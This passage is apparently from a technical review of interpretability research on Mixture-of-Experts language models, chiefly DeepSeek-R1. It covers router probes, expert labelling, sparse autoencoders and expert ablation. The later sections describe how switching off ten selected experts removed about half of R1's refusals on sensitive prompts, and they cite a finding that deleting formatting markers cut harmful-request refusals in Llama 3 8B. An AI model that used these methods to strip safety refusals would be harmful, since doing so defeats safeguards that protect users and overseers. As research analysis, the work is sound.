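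Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) make the best direct comparison of legibility in *Routes of Reasoning*. They recorded Qwen3-30B-A3B solving 330 maths problems, and had another model label each part of its reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then trained linear probes to predict a token's label from either the router's 128 raw scores or the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the six labels and counts rare labels as much as common ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the most common label scores 0.096.

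| Input to the probe | Numbers used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores, best layer | 128 | 0.608 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Router scores, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden states, nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

Router scores compactly summarize what the model is doing, with no extra training needed to compress the hidden state. But probes on router scores and probes on hidden states did equally well when given the same number of inputs from the same layers. Router scores also reflect more than the presence of words like "Wait". On whole segments, a probe on router scores reached 0.709, compared with 0.566 for one that counted words.

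These probes used the scores of all 128 experts, which a bare routing record omits. In a separate experiment, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng trained a probe only on how often each expert ran in four layers. It reached 0.701 on new answers from the same dataset but 0.561 on other subjects. So even the bare record contains a good deal of information about the kind of reasoning, though reading it still requires labeled examples and a trained probe.

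Routing may also help by leaving out part of the hidden state. Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of the hidden state that the router uses, by the part it can't use, and by the whole state. Automated scoring rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three cases. Ten tokens from one group included an average of 4.3 different tokens when grouped by the part the router uses, 1.1 when grouped by the part it can't use, and 1.4 when grouped by the whole state. Groups based on the whole state were mostly repetitions of one word, while those based on the router's part contained different words with a similar function.

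However, the routing record alone leaves out much of what determines the model's next step. In the same study, the part of the hidden state that could not affect routing in one layer predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time, compared with about 35% for the part that did affect routing.

Researchers can intervene on a model's computation by changing its routing, even if they can't interpret the routing record. The router's choice determines which experts run, so changing it changes the computation by definition. Only experiments can show whether this also changes the answer, and whether it does so predictably.

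Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, raised the router scores of chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without directly editing the hidden state. At a colon in Python code, they promoted the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for randomly chosen experts. Promoting the experts for Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did, but their total probability was still under 1% and the generated text hardly changed.

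The method also gave the promoted experts a weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a normal first choice, so the intervention was stronger than a change of experts alone. The choice of experts did matter, though. With the weight set near 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words about 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model, while random experts had no such effect.

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, promoting religion experts had no effect. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that no single expert has enough influence over a concept because the model's experts are small and its shared experts are always active. R1 has the same design and many more routed experts per layer, so the effects in Qwen may not carry over to it.

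Overall routing statistics are also a poor guide to which experts to change. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested three MoE architectures by switching off experts at individual tokens. Statistics such as how often an expert runs, or its average weight when it does, did not reliably predict whether removing it would change the model's behaviour. The expert's weight at the token in question was a better predictor. Researchers can therefore use saved gate weights to find experts that may matter for a particular answer, then test them by removing them.

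## Are experts easier to interpret than the parts of a dense model?

The neurons inside experts seem easier to interpret than neurons in dense models. It is less clear whether whole experts are easy to interpret. One group of researchers found that a single sentence can describe most experts, while another found that a typical expert serves many unrelated purposes. Both groups studied models much smaller than R1.

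### Why dense models are hard to read

Many neurons in a dense model respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes it hard to read the model's state from a list of its active neurons. For example, if a neuron is active on both legal citations and recipes, we can't tell from its activity which of them the model is processing, and switching it off affects both.

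The usual explanation is superposition. A list of $n$ numbers has only $n$ directions at right angles, but a model can represent many more concepts if it lets their directions overlap. For example, it could represent three concepts with two numbers by giving law the direction (1, 0), cooking (−0.5, 0.87) and chess (−0.5, −0.87). In a text about law alone, the model's state is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for law and −0.5 for the other two, so a rule that ignores negative values detects only law. If law and cooking occur together, the values for both fall to 0.5. If all three occur together, their directions cancel out and the model detects none of them.

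Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes individual numbers hard to interpret, since the first number in this example changes with every concept.

An MoE layer might reduce the overlap between concepts, because each expert processes only some of the tokens and may need to represent fewer concepts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy MoE networks trained on synthetic data were consistently more monosemantic than dense ones, meaning their units came closer to representing one concept each.

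### Neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as verbs, function calls in code and fractions in the typesetting language LaTeX. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. In every dense layer and every expert, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves, then trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier does well with $k = 1$, a single neuron detects the concept well.

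Each classifier's F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are correct) with recall (the share of matching tokens that the classifier flags). In the MoE models, a classifier using one neuron often scored nearly as high as one using 64. Dense models did much worse with one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B even scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

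The scores were also higher in models that select a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128, scored higher than Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8. R1 selects 8 of 256, so its neurons should be even cleaner if the trend continues. Herbst and colleagues did not have enough GPU memory to test V3, but they expect their findings to hold for it.

The comparison favours MoE models because they have more components to choose from. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert of an MoE model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Mixtral has only 256 experts, so the trend with sparser routing could partly reflect the number of experts available.

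They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They describe balancing the tokens before this filter, but not after it. If 90% of an expert's remaining tokens fit the concept, a classifier that labels every token a match has an F1 of about 0.95. The filter also excludes matching tokens that went to other experts, so a neuron can score well as a verb detector even if most verbs never reach it. The results are still decent evidence for cleaner neurons, especially since they agree with the results from toy networks, but the true advantage is probably smaller than the measured one.

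### One label per expert

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They ran about two million tokens of varied text through a model and measured an expert's effect on each token by multiplying its gate weight by the size of its output. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, 20 of the passages where the expert had its largest effects, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and Gemini wrote a one-sentence label. In a separate step, Gemini used the label to pick out 10 other passages where the expert had large effects, which were mixed with 10 passages for other experts.

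The researchers labelled about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and its label had a perfect score. Another completes rules from role-playing games, and one in Qwen responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, sometimes within one subject, rather than covering a whole subject or responding to particular words.

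To check the labels, the researchers took 30 OLMoE experts and had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each, using only the expert's label. Each sentence had a target word that the expert should make more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word's score. This test is easy to pass, because OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer and the rest contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution would pass. The routing results are better evidence, since the router left the expert out about 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. The labels therefore predict routing, but the researchers never removed an expert to see whether the model stopped performing the task.

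They also grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging clusters can only reduce the measured difference between two distributions, so narrow clusters will nearly always give a higher score. The higher score alone is therefore not evidence of narrow specialization, though the size of the gap may be informative.

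The labels' main weakness is that they describe only an expert's largest effects. OLMoE's router sends an average of 12.5% of tokens to each expert, or about 250,000 of the two million. For each expert, the researchers kept only the 40 passages in which it had its largest effects, and drew both the examples for the label and the positive test cases from these 40. An expert with one strong role and many weaker ones could therefore get an excellent score with a label that describes only the strong one.

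One of their failures shows how this can happen. An OLMoE expert was labeled as completing abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 passages. But it also continued words such as "Answers" and "jungle", and handled file paths and web addresses. The label matched only 30% of the expert's test passages.

### Many unrelated features per expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that experts like this are typical. Their superposed specialization hypothesis is that each expert handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated features. A layer has far fewer experts than there are topics, grammatical patterns and formats in text, so many of these must share an expert. The question is whether the ones that share an expert are similar.

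They give two reasons why dissimilar features might share an expert. First, features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share parameters, just as law and cooking can share two numbers if few texts contain both. Second, load balancing spreads each subject over many experts if a training batch contains only a few subjects. This second reason probably matters less for V3, which balances its experts mainly over whole training batches rather than within each text.

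To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs for two models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. They measured how much each SAE feature helps an expert to be selected. Expert $i$'s routing margin is

$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

where $h_i$ is its raw router score and $\tau_i$ is the score it has to beat to get a place. The contribution of feature $f$ is approximately

$$c_{i,f} = z_f\, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

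where $z_f$ is how active the feature is, $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state, and $\nabla m_i$ shows how the margin changes when the hidden state changes. Suppose an expert's score is 2.0 and it has to beat 1.7, so its margin is 0.3. If a feature has an activity of 2 and each unit adds 0.25 to the margin, it contributes 0.5. Without that feature the margin would be −0.2, and the router would choose another expert.

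For each expert, they ranked features by how much more they contribute on tokens where the router selects that expert than on other tokens. They then had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one coherent subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. Random features would fall into about 16.6. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, about two thirds of the way from a single subject to a random collection.

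One example is expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers chose at random. Its features include words for bruises and other injuries, the ends of brand names, electronic components such as diodes, and punctuation in code and legal citations.

A language model used the same features to write descriptions of experts. For each of an expert's top 45 features, it was given passages where the feature was active and the expert ran, and passages where the feature was active but the expert did not run. It combined these into one description. A second model then used the description to predict whether the expert ran in each of 100 new passages. The expert ran in 15 of them. The table gives the average F1 scores. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26.

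| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert (no written description) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert has its largest effects (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| SAE features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, one version of RouterInterp had an average precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. That amounts to finding about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and wrongly flagging 11 others. This is better than the alternatives, but still a rough guide to the expert's behaviour. Each added feature also makes the description longer, so some of the improvement comes from giving up the simplicity that made experts attractive.

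SAE features predict routing better when a classifier uses them directly, without a written description. In the middle layer that the researchers highlight for each model, the classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.73 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.56 for predictions from the current token. The advantage depends on the quality of the SAE. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, where the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state is worst, a classifier that used the most active raw entries of the hidden state did better.

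### Where the two accounts conflict

The same labelling method got an F1 score above 0.8 from Herbst and colleagues and around 0.3 from Lasy and colleagues, partly because their tests differed. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. Their positive passages were also the expert's strongest cases, while Lasy and colleagues used passages containing any token that the router sent to the expert. A single label can therefore describe an expert's strongest cases and still miss most of the occasions on which it runs.

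The finding of cleaner neurons also doesn't settle whether experts are easier to interpret. Each of the 2,048 neurons in an R1 expert could respond to exactly one concept while the expert as a whole dealt with hundreds of unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues get from neurons to experts by assuming that the router sends each expert a coherent family of tokens, but Lasy and colleagues dispute that assumption.

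But the clusters in *RouterInterp* can't rule out that experts perform narrow tasks, because they group features by what the text is about. An expert that closes brackets would respond to brackets in physics papers, computer code and legal citations, so its features might well end up in separate clusters even though it always performs the same task. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing.

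*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) argues for narrow specialization using an SAE with about a million features. In every layer, more than half of the features had one dominant expert. This is compatible with both accounts, because the same expert can be dominant for many features. Even if a layer had 384 experts, half a million features would average more than 1,300 per expert.

Researchers could test whether an expert has one task or several unrelated roles by comparing what it does with different kinds of input. They would sample evenly from all the tokens the router sends to the expert, including those on which it has little effect, and group them by SAE feature. For Expert 2, one group would contain injuries and another electronic components. If the expert has one task, its outputs for the two groups should change the hidden state in a similar way and rely on many of the same neurons. If it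 has several unrelated roles, the outputs should differ, and switching off the neurons that are active on injuries should not change its effect on electronic components. Neither paper reports such a test.

For R1, the answer may also depend on its large number of experts. Each layer of R1 has 256, while a layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32, so each expert in gpt-oss-20b has to serve more purposes. The removal experiments on R1 show that some experts take part in maths but not that those experts do nothing else, so the experiments don't settle the question.

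### Can the top expert stand in for the layer?

R1's routing would be easier to interpret if one of the eight selected experts contributed most of their combined output. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested this in an early DeepSeekMoE model, which has two shared experts and selects six of its 64 routed ones. They compared the hidden state after adding all six experts' outputs with the one after adding only the output of the expert with the highest gate weight. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.95 in some layers. When the model used one routed expert instead of six, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose by only 5%.

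The similarity figure is weak evidence, because both vectors contain the hidden state from before the experts ran. Suppose that state is (10, 0), the top expert alone adds (0, 1), and all six together add (0, −1). The two additions are opposites, yet the resulting states, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Perplexity is a better measure because it reflects the model's actual predictions. The perplexity result suggests that the other five experts make little difference to predictions on ordinary text, as long as the rest of the model still works. But it could also mean that the routed experts as a group matter little for these texts. Running the model with no routed experts would help distinguish these explanations.

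Chaudhari and colleagues did not test V3 or R1. R1's gate weights are spread over eight experts, and small errors have more time to accumulate in its long chains of thought. If one expert per layer were still enough, a useful routing record would need only 58 expert numbers per token instead of 464.

### Experts designed to be readable

Another approach is to design a model so that its experts are easier to interpret. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, each expert amounts to a single neuron that reads the hidden state along one direction and writes its result along another. The model has 1,024 of these experts in each of eight layers and selects four at a time.

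The router places tokens and experts in the same 64-dimensional space and selects the experts at the smallest angle to the token. A researcher can therefore see from the weights alone which experts are neighbours. Multiplying an expert's output direction by the model's output table gives a list of the words the expert promotes. One expert's list begins with "before", "after" and "prior", and another's with "London", "Paris" and "Berlin".

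Even in this design, only about 15% of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists. The researchers call the experts "monosemantic by construction", but they judged 65% to be moderately polysemantic, so an expert restricted to one direction can evidently still represent more than one concept.

The labels helped predict the effects of interventions. Moving the router's position towards an expert for time words raised their probability by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking an expert for place names lowered their probability by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. That control is weak, because the router selects only four of 1,024 experts, so a random one usually would not have run anyway. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, so the special router isn't needed to control experts, though it makes them easier to find.

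This whole model has 76 to 84 million parameters, fewer than two of R1's experts have together. Applying the same method to R1 would produce 2,048 word lists for each expert, one per neuron, and the lists might have nothing in common.

Designs like this can also reduce performance. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) points out that experts with different roles in a standard MoE layer still write to the same parts of the hidden state, which mixes their contributions. Its alternative design, which is meant to make those parts interpretable, had an average loss of 2.417, compared with 2.452 for dense models with the same amount of computation and 2.22 for a standard MoE. The more interpretable design therefore kept only about 15% of the standard MoE's advantage over dense models.

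### Sparse autoencoders trained on R1

The main alternative to interpreting R1's experts is to train an SAE on its hidden states. The interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for the full R1 model in 2025 and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. It trained a general SAE on varied reasoning and the other on mathematical reasoning. According to the model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for the general SAE and replaced it on 17 April. The release's name indicates that both SAEs cover layer 37.

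The features include one for backtracking, in which R1 abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Goodfire also changed R1's behaviour by strengthening features. Strengthening a feature for division made R1 switch to a different operation when asked for 1024 times 2. Strengthening another feature, which Goodfire named "Answer Quickly", shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life.

In these experiments, steering R1 unexpectedly failed from the first token of the chain of thought and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt. Another unexpected result was that the active features changed sharply between the prompt with this opening, the rest of the reasoning, and the final answer.

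As steering on some features grew stronger, R1 first showed the intended change, then returned to its original behaviour, and finally produced incoherent text. Goodfire tentatively suggests that R1 detects the disturbance and corrects for it. The company presents these results as early observations from selected examples and has not measured how often the effects occur.

Unlike a list of experts, each SAE feature has a strength and a plausible meaning, and a researcher can increase that strength without knowing which experts respond to it. A routing record might also change when R1 finishes its opening phrase, but someone would still have to work out what the change meant. But a routing record at least narrows down which parameters produced the hidden state, while the SAE features only describe that state at one layer.

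SAEs take more computation and storage, though perhaps less than the phrase "large training effort" suggests. Goodfire has not published figures for R1, but its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives them for Kimi K2 Thinking, an MoE model with a trillion parameters. Collecting the hidden states of three billion tokens at one layer took about 33 terabytes of storage and 480 processor-hours (about six hours on ten servers with eight graphics processors each), not counting the training of the SAE itself. R1's routing record for as many tokens would take about 1.4 terabytes for all its MoE layers. Small models need far less computation. Lasy and colleagues trained four SAEs for OLMoE in about two hours on a single processor.

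RouterInterp also weakens the argument that experts make SAEs unnecessary. The best descriptions of experts in its comparison depended on SAE features, so describing R1's experts the same way would first require training SAEs for the relevant layers.

### How many units does R1 need?

R1 has 14,848 routed experts, few enough to label. But each layer has only 256, and R1 surely distinguishes more than 256 concepts at each layer. Even the small SAE that Olson and colleagues trained on one layer of R1 had 112 features for each expert in that layer. The SAEs for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features per layer, or 4,096 per expert.

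We can't treat these figures as the true number of concepts, because researchers choose an SAE's size before training it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. An expert, by contrast, is a fixed part of the released model.

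Dense models may also contain divisions of labour similar to those between the experts in an MoE model, even though their architecture doesn't mark them. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) found that sparse, expert-like networks can approximate the feed-forward layers of dense models well.

Combinations of experts allow much finer distinctions than single experts. R1's router can choose among about 70 trillion sets of eight experts in each layer. A token about injuries and a token about diodes might share one expert and differ in the other seven, so the full set could separate uses that one expert combines. But interpreting sets would mean giving up the short list of named parts that made experts appealing.

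Researchers can also use features to decide which experts to examine. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) trained crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but learn from two versions of a model together. They compared ordinary MoE models with versions adapted to individual users, found features linked to the adaptation, and identified the experts associated with those features. Amplifying those experts made the ordinary models behave more like the adapted ones.

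The neurons inside experts are another possible unit of analysis, and studying them doesn't require an SAE. R1's routed experts contain about 30 million neurons. If Herbst and colleagues' findings hold for R1, many of these could individually have a recognizable meaning. The routing record would then narrow down which neurons to examine for a given token, since only about 950,000, or 3%, run for any one token.

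## Can switching experts off change what DeepSeek-R1 says?

Switching experts off can change what R1 says to some extent. In February 2025, Dahlke and colleagues at the German software consultancy TNG switched off ten of R1's 14,848 routed experts. R1 then answered about half of the politically sensitive questions it had refused before. When they switched off a different set of ten, R1 reasoned in Chinese instead of English on 43 of 400 arithmetic questions.

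The chosen experts clearly affect what R1 writes. Their role is less clear, because the method for finding them could also pick experts that respond to a subject or to the language of the prompt.

### How the researchers chose the experts

To find experts linked to refusals, Dahlke and colleagues needed similar prompts that R1 treats differently. They made 756 prompts from the template "What happened {time} {place}?", filling in years from 1980 to 2025 or phrases such as "yesterday", and places such as Beijing, London or the Berlin Wall. R1 refused some prompts with a fixed apology and gave others a direct, rather generic answer, in both cases without reasoning. It reasoned at length before answering the rest.

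They call their method functional Token Resonance Imaging (fTRI), after the fMRI scans used to study brains. For each prompt, they counted how many of its tokens each expert ran for, then averaged these counts over the refused prompts and over the others. An expert's score for refusal is

$$d_i = \bar a_i(\text{refused}) - \bar a_i(\text{not refused})$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average count for expert $i$. An expert that runs for 2.5 tokens of the average refused prompt and 0.5 tokens of the average other prompt scores 2. Only a few experts stood out from the rest, and the researchers took the ten with the highest scores.

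In a blog post about the work, Dahlke and colleagues describe the comparison differently, as one between refused prompts and reasoned prompts only. This could change which experts score highest. R1 skips its reasoning both when it refuses and when it answers directly, so comparing refusals with reasoned prompts alone could also pick experts related to skipping the reasoning.

### What suppression and stimulation do

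To suppress an expert, the researchers let the router select its eight experts as usual. If the target was among them, they set its gate weight to zero and scaled up the other seven to restore the total. No ninth expert took its place. To stimulate an expert, they added it to the selection for every token, dropping the weakest of the eight if necessary. They gave it the same weight as the strongest expert and rescaled all the weights.

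The table shows both operations on one token. The router selected experts A to H, and X is one of the experts it left out.

| Expert | Original gate weight | After suppressing A | After stimulating X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C to G together | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Suppression changes a layer's output only for tokens that would have used the target expert, while stimulation changes it for nearly every token. Both operations also affect other experts. Suppressing A, for example, makes the other seven experts' outputs 25% stronger, so part of any effect could come from them.

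### What happened to the refusals

The table shows how R1's responses changed when the researchers suppressed experts.

| Experts suppressed | Prompts | Refusals that became answers | Answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with the highest scores | 756 from the template | About 40% | None |
| Ten random experts | 756 from the template | About 9% | About 1% |
| Ten with the highest scores | 1,360 on sensitive topics | 52% | 1.3% |

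The template prompts are an easy test, because the researchers had used the same prompts to choose the experts. The 1,360 sensitive prompts came from a public collection with many wordings, so that result shows the effect doesn't depend on the template. But Dahlke and colleagues report no random control for that collection.

Responses counted as answers here may not be informative. In *R1dacted*, a study of political censorship in R1, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, after filtering out those that other models flagged as harmful. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. Dahlke and colleagues would probably have classed these statements as direct answers, so some of the lost refusals may have become stock statements. Their own example is also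 modest. R1 had refused to say what happened "yesterday at Berlin Wall", and with the ten experts suppressed it replied that the wall fell in November 1989.

Stimulating the ten experts had weaker effects on refusals. R1 refused about 10% of the prompts it had answered directly before and 3.6% of those it had reasoned about. It also stopped refusing about 3% of the prompts it had refused before.

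Stimulation had a larger effect on whether R1 reasoned at all. R1 stopped reasoning on 17% of the prompts it had reasoned about before, usually giving a direct answer instead of a refusal. Suppression could do the reverse. With the ten experts off, R1 began to reason about a question on the Berlin Wall in 2023 that it had previously answered directly. Some of the ten may therefore have more to do with skipping the reasoning than with refusing. However, Dahlke and colleagues don't report stimulating randomly chosen experts for comparison, and forcing any ten experts on for every token might disturb R1 enough to stop it reasoning.

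Suppressing the ten experts left between 48% and 60% of the refusals in place, depending on the prompts, so those experts can't be the only part of R1 that produces refusals. Dahlke and colleagues conclude that such behaviours are "at least partially" encoded in small groups of experts, which fits these figures. The remaining refusals could depend on experts just below the cut-off, on the shared experts or on attention. Suppressing 1, 5, 20 and 50 experts and plotting the number of refusals could narrow this down. If the number levelled off after ten, experts further down the same ranking would not explain the remaining refusals.

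### Switching the language of R1's reasoning

Late in R1's development, DeepSeek trained it to refuse, so refusals might be unusually easy to remove. Dahlke and colleagues therefore tried a second behaviour, the language R1 reasons in. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, while R1 consistently uses one, which they took as a sign that training had firmly established the habit.

The researchers asked R1 to add two numbers from 1 to 10. Each prompt was in English or Chinese and asked for an answer in English, asked for one in Chinese, or didn't specify a language. That gives 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 prompts. R1 reasoned in English on 400 of them and in Chinese on 200. The researchers ranked experts by how much more they ran on the prompts that led to English reasoning, then suppressed the top ten.

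R1 switched to Chinese on 43 of the 400 prompts (10.75%), compared with one prompt (0.25%) when the researchers suppressed ten unrelated experts instead. The share of responses that changed is much smaller than for refusals, but the contrast with the control is sharper, because random disturbance changed about 9% of the refusals on the template prompts and almost never changed the language. However, the 400 prompts are nearly identical sums, so they are much weaker evidence than 400 independent tests.

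The main weakness is that the ranking probably compared English prompts with Chinese ones. The counts are consistent with R1 reasoning in English on all 300 English questions and the 100 Chinese questions that requested English, and in Chinese on the other 200. If so, three quarters of the prompts in the English group were in English and every prompt in the Chinese group was in Chinese, so an expert that merely processes English text would score very highly.

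Studies of other MoE models make this explanation plausible. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared routing on translations of the same texts in four models. The models used different experts for different languages in the first and last layers and more similar ones in the middle. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. The expert that Dahlke and colleagues highlight for English reasoning is in layer 4 of R1, near the input, where we would expect routing to depend on language. The other nine are in layers 12 to 43, where the difference between languages is usually smaller, so this explanation fits them less well.

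One published example suggests that switching off the ten experts changed the language of R1's reasoning without stopping it from understanding the prompt. The prompt, written in Chinese, was to add 10 and 5 and give the answer in English. R1 originally reasoned in English. With the experts off, it reasoned in Chinese but still noted that the user wanted the answer in English.

Even so, the prompt in this example gives R1 conflicting cues. The Chinese question favours reasoning in Chinese, while the request favours English, so a small change might be enough to switch the language. Dahlke and colleagues don't break the 43 switches down by type of prompt. If all of them occurred on the 100 prompts of this kind, the rate there was 43%, and the rate on questions written in English was zero. Suppression would then have changed the language only when the cues conflicted, and would have failed to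 override a clear cue. In a related test, Athmaram and colleagues could not steer the language of Qwen3-30B-A3B by promoting experts.

### Experts for the topic or for refusing?

The refusal test has a similar problem, because the subject of a prompt largely determines whether R1 refuses it. In the template prompts, R1 refused questions about certain events and places in China, including many about Beijing and Shanghai. An expert that runs on the names of Chinese cities would score highly even if it had no part in causing the refusals.

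Suppose R1 gets 500 prompts and refuses 100 of them. Of the refused prompts, 80 are about Chinese cities, compared with 20 of the other 400. One expert runs for two tokens of every prompt about a Chinese city, and another runs for the last token of every prompt that R1 refuses.

| Expert | Average count, refused prompts | Average count, other prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on Chinese cities | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
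| Runs before a refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The expert for cities gets the higher score because it runs for more tokens. Switching it off might also reduce refusals, since R1 might no longer recognize the question as one about a sensitive place. So we can't tell from a fall in refusals which kind of expert the researchers switched off.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in dense models, the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it are most visible at different tokens. The paper compares hidden states at the last word of a request with those at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. When the models wrongly accepted a harmful request, the hidden state at the last word resembled those for harmful requests they refused. At the end of the markers, it resembled those for harmless requests they accepted. Removing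 the markers lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, and by smaller amounts in two other models.

If R1 works in a similar way, summing expert use over the whole prompt is a poor way to find the experts involved in refusal, because most tokens carry the subject and only the last few reflect the decision. Ranking experts by their use on those last tokens would be a better start. *SAFEx* (2025) similarly distinguishes between experts in MoE models that identify harmful content and those that control refusal.

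The researchers' map of the prompts also suggests that routing mainly reflected the subject. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to plot each prompt's expert counts in two dimensions. One cluster contained refused questions about China. The others corresponded to recent events, the 1980s and the 1990s, and each contained both refused and answered prompts. For example, R1 answered most questions about recent events directly but refused some questions about the Berlin Wall. If the counts had mainly reflected whether R1 refused, these refused prompts should have been near the refused questions about China.

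The 1,360 sensitive prompts don't separate topic from behaviour either, because they are also about China. They do, however, draw more than one kind of refusal. Naseh and colleagues examined a version of the same public collection and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the prompts, many of which were harmful in themselves. If suppressing the ten experts worked equally well on harmful requests and harmless political questions, the experts would seem to have a fairly general role in refusals, but Dahlke and colleagues give only the overall figure.

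Suppression turned at least one refusal about the Berlin Wall into an answer. This is evidence against the topic explanation, because an expert for Chinese cities should have little effect on a question about Germany. But the ten experts may include some of each kind, and suppressing random experts also changed some refusals. Counting the changed answers for each place would provide much better evidence than one example, and the researchers could do this with the responses they already have.

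### How weak a random control can be

Dahlke and colleagues describe only one random set of ten experts for the refusal test, so we can't tell how much the result varies between sets. Another set might have changed 3% or 15% of the refusals.

They also didn't match the random experts to the chosen ones by how often they run. An expert in R1 runs for about 3% of tokens on average, so ten random experts would run about three times in total while R1 reads a ten-token prompt. The chosen experts probably ran much more often on the refused prompts, because experts that do so score higher. In their blog post, Dahlke and colleagues note that 10 to 20 experts were very active on a question about the Berlin Wall, while others never ran. A random set of ten would have at most about a 1.3% chance of including any of those very active experts. Suppressing the chosen experts was therefore probably a much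 larger intervention than suppressing random ones, whatever the chosen experts do.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that occasionally produce extremely large outputs, and found ten in R1, five routed and five shared. With those ten switched off, R1's average score on five science, maths and coding benchmarks fell from 75.6 to 1.8, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Switching off ten random experts instead barely changed the average, which was 75.5 even when they came from the same layers as the original ten.

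The important experts in that study act strongly on the first token of a text, and later layers rely on the resulting large values to distribute attention. They don't specialize in maths or coding, but a researcher who tested R1 only on maths could easily have mistaken them for maths experts, and a control that switched off random experts would have seemed to confirm the mistake. None of the ten experts that Dahlke and colleagues chose for English reasoning is among them, so this mechanism doesn't explain the switch to Chinese.

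The same result makes the 9% change in refusals under random suppression look surprisingly large. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so R1 may refuse a borderline question on one run and answer it on the next. Running the unmodified model twice would show how many refusals change by chance.

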